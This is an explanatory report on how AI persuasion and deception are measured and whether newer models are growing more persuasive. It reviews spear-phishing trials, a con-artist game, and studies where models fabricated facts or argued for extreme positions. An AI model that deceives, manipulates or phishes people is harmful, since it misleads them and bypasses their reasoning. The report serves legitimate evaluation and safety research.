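# Measuring Year-over-Year Progress in AI Persuasion and Deception

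## Persuasion, deception and the claim of yearly progress

AI systems that write and converse can change what people think and do, and researchers have tested how well they do it. Some tests give volunteers an argument that a model wrote. Others put volunteers in a live text conversation with a model, or send simulated scam emails and count how many recipients click the link. Many people conclude from these tests that AI gets better at persuading and deceiving every year.

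In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent scam emails to 101 people and called the results a significant improvement on similar studies from the year before. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported in *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) that AI went from 31 percent less effective than the company's human testers in 2023 to 24 percent more effective in March 2025.

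Both statements compare one year with another, but Heiding and colleagues compared their trial with earlier studies, while Hoxhunt compared AI emails with emails from human specialists. Neither comparison shows that a newer model influences people more than an older one did under the same conditions.

### Terms

Persuasion means changing what a person believes, prefers or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. Definitions vary mostly in breadth. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) defines it fairly narrowly as communication intended to shift beliefs, opinions or attitudes. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an overview for the research organisation Forethought, also counts capturing attention, building relationships and discovering new ideologies. Linch finds it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive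 current systems are. Such a broad definition makes that difficulty unsurprising, because it is much harder to test whether a model could start a movement than whether a fifteen-minute chat changed someone's view of a policy.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, where the system was instructed to do so or the falsehood serves its goal. This excludes honest mistakes, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. Persuasion and deception overlap. A chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk someone into a donation persuades without deceiving, whereas a persuasive email from an invented professor does both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, places manipulation between the two. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception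 as a special case.

Persuasion scores often combine results from true and false content. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic tested its Claude models by giving each one four different prompts and averaging the results. The prompt that allowed the model to make up facts and sources was the most persuasive overall. A rise in such an average could therefore come from better arguments or more convincing fabrications.

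Social engineering means getting a person to do something that harms their security, such as clicking a link or revealing a password. Phishing does this through fraudulent messages, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do or agrees to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. A test that counted only successful persuasion would rank the refusing models last, although a refusal doesn't show how persuasive a model would have been had it complied.

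Propensity also covers what models do without being asked. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated everyday conversations in which users wanted information or advice, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, against 63 percent of human comments on the same topics. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the techniques include logical argument and encouragement. It describes how models write, and replies counted whether or not they changed anyone's mind. In a study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how far participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the shifts, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

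### Reading an effect

This invented example shows how researchers turn opinions into a number. Suppose 400 people rate their support for a new bus lane from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups of 200. One group chats with an AI that argues for the bus lane, and the other, the control group, chats with an AI about cooking. Afterwards, the average rating is 58 in the first group and 51 in the control group.

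The persuasive effect is the difference between those two averages, 7 percentage points (pp). A percentage point is one step on a 0–100 attitude scale, or the unit of difference between two percentages. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the AI with the full 8-point shift from 50 to 58, although one of those points had nothing to do with its arguments. Percentage points also differ from percent. If a click rate goes from 10% to 15%, it has risen by 5 pp, or by 50 percent, and a headline could report either figure.

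A trial with another 400 people would have given a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If the experiment were repeated many times and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. The interval's width depends on how much participants differ and how many there are. With a standard deviation of 25 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points. The interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or roughly 2 to 12 percentage points. The AI very probably had some effect on support for the bus lane, but the effect could be small or fairly large.

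Control conditions differ widely between real studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants had a neutral chat with a chatbot, like the cooking chat above. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Anthropic's control participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. That design catches careless answering but would miss opinions drifting on the topics being tested. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, the control group received an ordinary phishing email. Because the controls differ, effects of the same size, such as 7 pp, are not comparable across these studies.

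### What the studies measure

The simplest outcome to measure is a reader's rating of a text. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a 2025 safety document for the model o3-mini, describes a test built on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Human evaluators read a post and graded replies from models and from people on a scale of 1 to 5. This grade measures how strong an argument seems to a reader, whose own opinion may not have changed.

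OpenAI converted the same grades into a percentile among human writers, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80 to 90 percent. A percentile is easy to grasp, but it depends heavily on who the human writers were. It also has a ceiling, so a model already at the 90th percentile has little room to improve its score.

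In a head-to-head test, people see two messages and choose the more persuasive one. OpenAI did this with short political posts from different models, and o1 beat GPT-4o in 53.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Direct comparison is good at detecting small differences between models, but it doesn't measure how much the messages change people's views, since a reader can prefer one message even when neither would change their vote.

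Attitude change comes closer to what most people mean by persuasion. Participants report their opinion before and after reading or talking, on a 0–100 scale in Hackenburg and colleagues' work and a 1–7 scale in Anthropic's. Anthropic cautioned that participants may report a shift because they think the researchers want one, or may stick close to their first answer, and that most of its own participants moved by one step or not at all. The measure also doesn't show whether the change lasts or leads to any action.

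An average shift in opinion can also hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message instead of only at the start and end. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved part of the way back. The average of the two groups describes almost nobody, and a model could raise it either by shifting the responsive half further or by persuading people who had not moved before.

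Clicks and donations are measures of behaviour. People who click on a simulated phishing link do not know anyone is watching, which is an advantage. But a click is only the first step of an attack. A person who clicks may still close the page before typing a password, and Heiding and colleagues left what happens after the click to future work. Donations cost the giver real money, so they are harder to dismiss as politeness towards the experimenter, though the strength of this evidence depends on the sums. Hackenburg and colleagues measured real gifts to charity, but Linch objects that these were fractions of a pound and that the results may not carry over to higher-stakes decisions.

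Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive, so some tests use AI models instead. The model may act as a judge that grades a message, or as a simulated target that plays the person being persuaded. OpenAI used GPT-4o as the target in a game where another model plays a con artist and tries to get money from it. A version of o3-mini without safety mitigations received a payment in 79% of conversations but collected only 9% of the money on offer. The model looks highly capable or fairly weak depending on which figure is used, and neither figure was measured on people.

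The evidence on whether AI stand-ins behave like people is mostly discouraging. Anthropic tried AI judges in 2024 and found that their scores did not correlate well with human judgments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight newer models on 3,016 pairs of real ChangeMyView replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. They scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The best of them was the recent GPT-5.5, so newer models still did not match human judgments.

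*Ψ-Bench* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Its AI judge scored replies in human debates where the original poster had marked the successful ones, and it usually scored those higher than the unsuccessful ones. The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because a judge that accepts too many arguments will do badly on yes-or-no verdicts but can still rank arguments sensibly. Accepting too many arguments cannot explain all of it, though, because MiniMax-M2.5, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, erred almost equally in both directions and still got more than 43 percent of its verdicts wrong.

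Simulated targets also make models harder to compare. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models playing the target do not update their beliefs as people do, and that the choice of simulator changed the ranking of the persuader models. They used another AI model to grade how human the simulators seemed, which weakens that part of their case, but the change in rankings does not depend on the grader. A rising score against GPT-4o may equally show that models are getting better at persuasion in general or at persuading GPT-4o in particular.

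### Three meanings of a yearly trend

Even with a sound outcome measure, "AI is more persuasive than last year" can mean three different things.

An absolute trend is a rise in the effect itself, where newer models shift opinions by more points, or get more people to click, than older models did. Anthropic's 2024 study reported this type of trend among both its small and its large models, with each new generation shifting readers' ratings further than the one before.

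A relative trend, the kind Hoxhunt's headline is about, is a rise in AI's performance compared with that of people doing the same task. It depends on human performance as well as AI performance, and both can change. The invented figures below illustrate this for AI and human phishing emails sent to the same company's staff in two successive years.

| Share of recipients who click | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
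|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails | 12% | 10% | −2 pp |
| Human emails | 16% | 8% | −8 pp |
| AI minus human | −4 pp | +2 pp | +6 pp |

The AI emails got worse in absolute terms, because fewer people clicked on them, but they improved relative to the human-written emails, going from 25 percent less effective to 25 percent more effective. The staff may have become more alert, which reduced clicks on the human-written emails more than on the AI ones, or the company may have assigned weaker writers in the second year. We can't tell which from the table. Something similar happened at Hoxhunt, whose AI emails drew slightly fewer clicks in 2025 than in 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025), an outside analyst's comment, suggests that recipients had become better at spotting phishing.

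The two kinds of trend are also useful for different questions. A security manager needs the absolute figure to estimate how many staff will fall for next year's phishing emails. Predicting whether criminals will replace human writers with AI requires the relative figure, along with the costs.

A steady rate is a stronger claim than either, because it specifies how fast the change happens and can be used to make forecasts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that performance in some of the areas it tested was doubling every eight months. Heiding and colleagues drew a straight line from the previous year's results through their own and extended it to 2025. A straight line and a doubling curve give very different forecasts. Starting from an effect of 10 pp, a gain of 2 pp a year gives 16 pp after three years,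 while doubling every year gives 80 pp, and 160 pp the year after, which is impossible on a 0–100 scale. Two measurements are not enough to choose between the curves, because both can pass through any two points above zero.

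## Comparing successive models under one protocol

A yearly trend needs at least two measurements of the same thing. For persuasion, that means giving the older and newer models the same task and instructions, recruiting the same kind of participants, and recording the outcome the same way. These fixed conditions are the protocol. If any of them changes along with the model, the difference in scores combines the effects of both changes.

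How persuasive a model appears can depend heavily on the test. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety document, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The AI material was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, but not overall. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Its audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of clips recorded by a person, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person. On the ChangeMyView test, however, GPT-4o's written replies ranked in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers.

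GPT-4o was worse at persuasion than people, about equal to them, or better than most of them, depending on the test. If OpenAI had used the voice test for GPT-4o and the Reddit test for its next model, the next model would have looked far more persuasive even if the two models were identical.

Scores also depend on the participants and topics. People who already agree with a message can't move much further towards it. For its 2024 study, Anthropic picked topics such as ethical guidelines for space exploration because it expected people to have less settled views on them. A newer model arguing about abortion could easily score lower than an older one arguing about space.

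Researchers also need to record how often each model attempts persuasion when asked, because a change in willingness can be mistaken for a change in skill. In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. By their 2026 test, GPT and Claude had become more reluctant to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini had become more willing.

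### Three generations of Claude

Anthropic's April 2024 study is old for this field, but its design is still one of the cleanest. It covered five Claude models from three generations and divided them into two classes. The compact class, of smaller and cheaper models, contained Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The frontier class contained Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, two opposing claims on each of 28 topics, using four prompts per claim. For comparison, three people wrote an argument for each claim, and Anthropic promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. The score is the average shift in readers' ratings on the 1–7 scale. Three of the study's 3,832 participants read each argument, giving 672 readings for each model and 504 for the human writers.

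Scores rose with each generation in both classes. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the five models and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Because all five were tested in the same study, a change in the public mood or in recruitment cannot explain the order.

Calling the compact class's results a "trend" is a slight overstatement, because two models allow only one comparison. Anthropic's error bars also show one standard error, which is much narrower than a 95% interval, so a visible step between neighbouring scores is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks. When two error bars just touch, the scores differ by only 1.4 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

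Anthropic described its result as a rise in persuasiveness as models get "larger and more capable", but its two model classes only partly separate a model's size from its age. Claude 3 Opus may have been more persuasive than Claude 2 because Anthropic had found better training methods, or because it had built a bigger model.

The study became known for a different finding, that Claude 3 Opus was roughly as persuasive as people. The human arguments scored slightly higher. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two are equal. If readers' shifts had a standard deviation of one step on the scale (an assumed figure), the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.12 steps either side of the estimate. A gap of 0.12 steps is equivalent to about one reader in eight moving an extra step, which is a fair amount in a study where most readers moved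 one step or not at all.

The human writers were not trained persuaders, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts might have outperformed both them and the models. Anthropic noted that this affects the comparison with people but not the ranking of the models. For anyone interested in chatbots, a more serious limit is that each reader saw a single written argument and could not reply.

### OpenAI's changing tests

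OpenAI published persuasion results for several successive models, but the results are hard to combine into a trend because most of the tests covered one or two models.

| OpenAI test | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Political articles and chatbots | Comparison with professionally written articles | GPT-4o: ahead in 3 of 12 cases |
| Voice | Share of the human effect | GPT-4o: 78% for audio clips, 65% for conversations |
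| ChangeMyView | Percentile among human writers | GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini: all roughly 80 to 90 |
| Short political posts | Share of head-to-head comparisons won | o1 against GPT-4o: 53.3% |
| MakeMePay, the con-artist game | Payments from a simulated target | o3-mini without safety mitigations: paid in 79% of conversations, 9% of the money |

Only ChangeMyView put three models on one scale, and all three scored near the top. Suppose grades follow a bell curve with the same spread for models and people. To climb from the 50th percentile to the 60th, a model must raise its average grade by 0.36 standard deviations. Climbing from the 80th to the 90th takes 0.62, and from the 90th to the 99th takes 1.48. A model at the 90th percentile must therefore improve about four times as much to gain nine points as a model at the 50th must improve to gain ten. Real progress between the three models could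 thus produce only small differences in percentile.

On the same assumption, o1's 53.3% win rate over GPT-4o in the head-to-head test corresponds to a lead of about 0.12 standard deviations. A lead of that size would lift a model from the 82nd percentile to the 84th, which is easy to miss in scores that span the 80s. The two tests used different tasks, so the calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem.

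When OpenAI surveyed participants in its voice study again a week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI audio clips. A later voice model could double a lasting effect of that size without much practical consequence.

These tests were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The first version, in 2023, included persuasion among the tracked categories. The April 2025 version removed it, and OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The change is defensible, since the harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they can reach. But it also removed the main reason for publishing a persuasion score with each major model.

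In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it monitors. The study by Akbulut and colleagues provides a method and a first set of results for Gemini 3 Pro. To measure a trend, Google DeepMind would have to repeat the procedure on a later model with comparable participants.

### Seven models in two rounds

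*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the largest recent comparison across companies, with two online experiments and a total of 19,145 participants. Participants in the AI groups had a text conversation with a model about either raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Most control participants watched an unrelated video.

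Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale. The researchers mainly reported these ratings in a simpler form, as the share of people who ended up on a given side. An effect of 20 pp means that the conversation put about 20 more people in every hundred on the model's side. Refusals hardly affected the results. The only one the researchers noted was in the second experiment, where Claude declined to take a side in one conversation.

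The first round, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, had 6,157 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The two rounds therefore include an older and a newer model from each of three companies. The two Claude models are the closest match, because both belong to Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small, fast model and Gemini 3 a flagship, so a gain between them could come from size. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, can reason at length before it answers.

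No participant had an equal chance of meeting the older or the newer model from one company, and the protocol changed between the rounds. In August, the models always argued for the tuition policy and against the higher minimum wage, whatever the participant thought. In November, they always argued against the participant's view, and participants could not give a neutral answer at the start.

The change of protocol makes the headline figures misleading. Averaged over both policies, Grok 4's persuasive effect fell by about a fifth, from about 15 pp in August to 12 pp in November, although the model was the same. Claude's effect was about 19 pp in both rounds, which taken at face value would mean that Claude did not improve.

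Grok 4 can help correct for this as an anchor model, an older model that researchers retest in each new round to separate changes in participants or task from changes in models. Subtracting Grok 4's change from another company's change gives a rough estimate of what the newer model added. The table does this for the two combinations of policy and side that appeared in both rounds. Chen, Kalla and Le reported the effects, which are in percentage points, but did not do the subtraction.

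| Older → newer model | Tuition, arguing for: August → November | Change minus Grok 4's | Minimum wage, arguing against: August → November | Change minus Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 → 31.4 | +8.7 | 15.9 → 16.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 19.0 → 22.5 | +3.2 | 11.7 → 14.0 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 20.9 → 25.2 | +4.0 | 14.1 → 13.4 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (both rounds) | 18.8 → 19.1 | – | 12.7 → 10.2 | – |

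All six differences favour the newer model, but most are small compared with their uncertainty, which is roughly 7 percentage points either way for tuition and 5 for the minimum wage if the estimates are independent. The true margins are somewhat narrower, because models tested in the same round share a control group. Claude's gain on tuition is clearly outside the margin, and GPT's gain on the minimum wage is close to the edge. The six differences are also not independent of one another. If Grok 4 did badly on the minimum wage in November by chance, that alone would raise all three figures in the last column.

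The results are less favourable on the full five-point scale. After subtracting Grok 4's change, Claude still gains 0.27 points on tuition, again more than its margin of error. But GPT's gain on the minimum wage falls to 0.07 points, well within the margin of error, and Gemini's disappears. Grok 4's own effect on the minimum wage rose on the five-point scale but fell on the simpler measure, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily.

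An anchor only corrects for changes that affect every model equally. In November, everyone who discussed tuition with a model arguing for it opposed the policy, whereas the August group was mixed. Claude may be especially good at persuading opponents, in which case Sonnet 4 might have done just as well with the November group. The anchor itself may also have changed. Grok 4's median output fell from 648 words per conversation to 579, perhaps because its instructions and the participants were different, or because xAI had changed the model.

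The prompt also affects which model is most persuasive. In both rounds, the researchers told half of the models simply to persuade and the other half to rely on information. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models under the plain prompt, at 20.4 pp, but the least persuasive under the information prompt, at 11.0 pp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 pp under the plain prompt to 20.3 pp under the information prompt. Relative to Grok 4, GPT gained about 8 pp between generations with the plain prompt and almost nothing with the information prompt. Using the same prompt for every model is necessary for a fair comparison, but not sufficient.

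The November conversations offer a possible explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Calls to action, such as urging the participant to phone a state representative, were associated with larger shifts in opinion, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. These are only correlations, and a model may call for action after a participant has already softened. It is also unclear whether the frequent calls to action were new in GPT-5 or already present in GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1's conversations were lost to a technical fault.

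Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased political persuasiveness, which is a stronger claim than these pairs support. They rely partly on a contrast with an earlier experiment, in which Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as human campaign material. In August 2025, the four models averaged 20.3 pp on tuition, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video.

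This is some evidence of progress, but it relies on a weak human benchmark to compare two studies. The video lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes. The minimum wage video also failed to load, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from the earlier experiment.

The ranking of models also fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion. Grok 4 was the newest of the four models in August, and the researchers cite its score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test of knowledge and reasoning, as about double that of OpenAI's o3. Yet it was the least persuasive of the four on tuition and the second least persuasive on the minimum wage. If general capability drove persuasiveness in any simple way, Grok 4 should have done much better.

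### The models in the expert contest

Hackenburg and colleagues used six models in their contest between AI and skilled human persuaders. Two came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6), two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.4), one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and one from xAI (Grok 4.20). Their three studies of attitude change are well suited to comparing model generations because they all used the same ten UK policy questions, information-based strategy, attitude scale and control condition.

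They describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer and used only that model in their later study of charitable giving. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, places both Opus models ahead of the other four in the newsletter *Import AI 462*, but does not rank those four. Anthropic's newer model therefore did better than its older one. But Opus 4.1, from August 2025, also finished ahead of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, both from 2026.

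The third study used only three of the six models, so the six were not all tested side by side. Judging by the dates, those three were probably Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the first two studies used the older three. Hackenburg and colleagues sent a follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two studies and five months after those in the third. That puts the first two studies in about November 2025 and the third in about April 2026. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 all came out in early 2026.

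If so, the contest includes an unplanned test of progress over about five months. Adding AI's lead to the effect of its human opponents gives an AI effect of 12.9 pp in the first study, 13.8 pp in the second and 12.8 pp in the third. The average effect did not rise with the newer models. Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 pp, so the studies could have missed a small gain, and averaging with weaker models could hide a strong result for Opus 4.6. Some participants may also have become harder to persuade, because people could take part in more than one study. Still, a large improvement across all three companies would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

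### Generations and companies

Newer Claude models outperformed older ones in all three series that included them, although the 2025 advantage was clear on only one of the two policies. The evidence for OpenAI is more limited, since o1 only narrowly outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-5's gain depends on the prompt and the scale. In the only Google comparison, the newer model was also larger. After the adjustment for Grok 4, the gains in the seven-model study range from about 2 to 9 pp and average about 4 pp.

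Differences between companies are at least as large. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 12.3 pp on tuition and 6.0 pp on the minimum wage, although the two models came out two months apart. Gemini 3, the newest model in that round, finished third overall.

This makes it easy to produce a trend by accident. Suppose one team tests GPT-4.1 on tuition in August and another tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. A reader comparing the two results would see the effect rise from 19.0 to 31.4 pp, a gain of almost two-thirds in three months, even though Claude Sonnet 4 was already 3.4 pp ahead of GPT-4.1 in August. If the teams instead test Claude Sonnet 4 and then Grok 4, the effect falls from 22.4 to 19.1 pp, and AI seems to be getting worse at persuasion.

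## Separating the model from its prompting, training and refusals

Even under one protocol, a score depends on more than a model's size or general ability. Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, affects how the model argues and what it refuses to argue for. Testers then add a prompt and sometimes tools, extra training or a second model that picks the best reply. Researchers call this elicitation because it brings out what a model can do.

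Changing the prompt can by itself reverse a trend. In the seven-model study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 17.1 pp with the plain prompt and 12.7 pp with the information prompt, while the newer GPT-5 scored 20.4 and 11.0 pp. A tester who gave GPT-4.1 the information prompt and GPT-5 the plain prompt would report a gain of 7.7 pp. Swapping the prompts would turn that into a loss of 6.1 pp.

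To find out which change matters, researchers can vary the model, the prompt and the training separately and assign people to the combinations at random.

### The Levers experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It covers three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 0–100 scale before and after talking to a model for an average of nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

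The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model and randomly chose which of eight persuasion strategies the model's prompt described. They also randomized whether the model had information about the participant, whether it had help designed to make it more persuasive, and whether the participant had a conversation with it or read a single message. The table gives the average gain from each change, with 95% intervals where reported.

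| Change | Compared with | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | Current compute | +1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Ten times the training compute, identical post-training | Current compute | +1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Ten times the training compute, developers' own post-training | Current compute | +0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | +3.50 pp |
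| Reward model choosing replies, open models | No reward model | +2.32 pp |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' models | No reward model | +0.63 pp |
| Information prompt | Basic prompt | +2.29 pp (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Personalization | No personalization | +0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 200-word message by GPT-4o | +2.94 pp |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | +3.60 pp |

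### Model size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's main training. It depends on the amount of text and the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B have similar numbers of parameters, but Llama3-8B used about four times the compute because its developer trained it on much more text.

The slope across all models reflects both size and post-training, since each company trains its models in its own way. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of many sizes the same conversational training on 100,000 example dialogues. Larger models were still more persuasive, so size has an effect of its own, but persuasiveness rises slowly with compute. Llama-3.1-405B took about 50 times the compute of Llama-3.1-8B, which at 1.83 pp per tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of about 3 pp.

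Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable slope with model size. The interval, from −1.18 to 1.85 pp, includes both zero and the slope for the open models, so it doesn't show that size has stopped mattering. In a direct comparison, the slope for the companies' models was shallower than the slope for the open models by 1.41 pp, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.76. This suggests that differences in post-training obscure or outweigh the effect of size.

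The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff helped run the experiments, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that persuasiveness rises with scale in both groups. The data don't fully support this claim for the companies' models.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. Their persuasive effects were 8.62 and 11.76 percentage points (pp), a gap of 3.14 pp. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested the two versions directly against each other, the difference was slightly larger, at 3.50 pp.

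Both versions argued under the same protocol in the same experiment, so the product did become more persuasive. On these figures, the system available as GPT-4o in April 2025 was about a third more persuasive in political discussions than the one available under the same name the previous September.

The researchers believe the two versions are the same size, so the gain is not evidence about the effect of scale. It probably came from new post-training, but this is an inference, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and outsiders cannot see what the company changed.

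*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, points out that the difference exceeds the predicted gain from 100 times more compute. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase, a gain of 3.50 pp would take about 160 times the compute. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the multiple could be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 2,000.

The results for two larger models in the study support the same point. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 used about five times as much training compute as GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok-3 used about 12 times as much. They scored 10.51 and 9.05 pp, both below the newer March version of GPT-4o. Based on the slope for all models, Grok-3 should have beaten GPT-4o by about 1.7 pp, but it scored 2.7 pp below the March version.

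The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o does not support a forecast that the next, larger model will be more persuasive still, because a later change to post-training could just as well make a model less persuasive. Someone who plotted the two versions by date and credited the rise to growing compute would miss this and expect a further increase.

The example also shows how an anchor model can fail. Suppose a tester had used "GPT-4o" as the anchor in September 2024 and again in April 2025 without fixing the version. The anchor would have gained about 3.5 pp, and the tester would have mistaken this gain for a change in the participants and subtracted it from every newer model's progress. An anchor must be either a dated version that the company has promised not to alter or an open model that the tester can store.

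### Size and single messages

In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that making models larger brought little further gain in persuasiveness (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, 2024). They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people in April and May 2024. They gave the open models identical post-training. A message from a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.77 percentage points.

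The effect rose by 1.26 pp for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 pp per doubling and 2.9 pp per tenfold increase. Returns diminish because going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds only as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the largest models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

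Most of the advantage of larger models came from completing the basic task more reliably. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, and the largest models scored a perfect 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between model size and persuasiveness was no longer statistically significant. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that the smallest models often failed to write a proper argument, and that extra size added little once a model could do so reliably.

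If so, the straight line should not continue beyond the largest models. Extended to a model ten times larger, it would predict another 2.9 percentage points. But Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, reports that the best-fitting curve in the published version of the study predicts less than 1 percentage point.

The two studies seem to disagree, because a tenfold increase in model size still brought a reliable gain in conversation when post-training was the same. They differ in country, issues and measure of size, so their slopes are not directly comparable. They also tested different tasks. A 200-word message has room for only a few points, which a fairly small model can already make well. In a conversation, a model also has to answer objections and keep producing relevant facts, so a better model has more opportunity to outperform a weaker one.

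The Levers experiments contain a hint of a ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be. The percentage gains that Hackenburg and colleagues reported for conversation imply that a single message shifted opinion by about 7 pp, whether GPT-4o or the larger GPT-4.5 wrote it. The comparison is rough because the two models wrote their messages in different experiments.

The format of a test therefore affects the trend as well as the score. A test that used single messages every year could show no progress while models continued to improve in conversation. Switching from single messages to conversations would raise the score by about 3 percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

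### What the tester adds

The basic prompt in the Levers experiments was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt, an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence, raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 pp, a 27 percent increase. The next-best strategy raised it by 1.37 pp. Fitting the argument to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, two techniques that human campaigners use, both did worse than the basic prompt.

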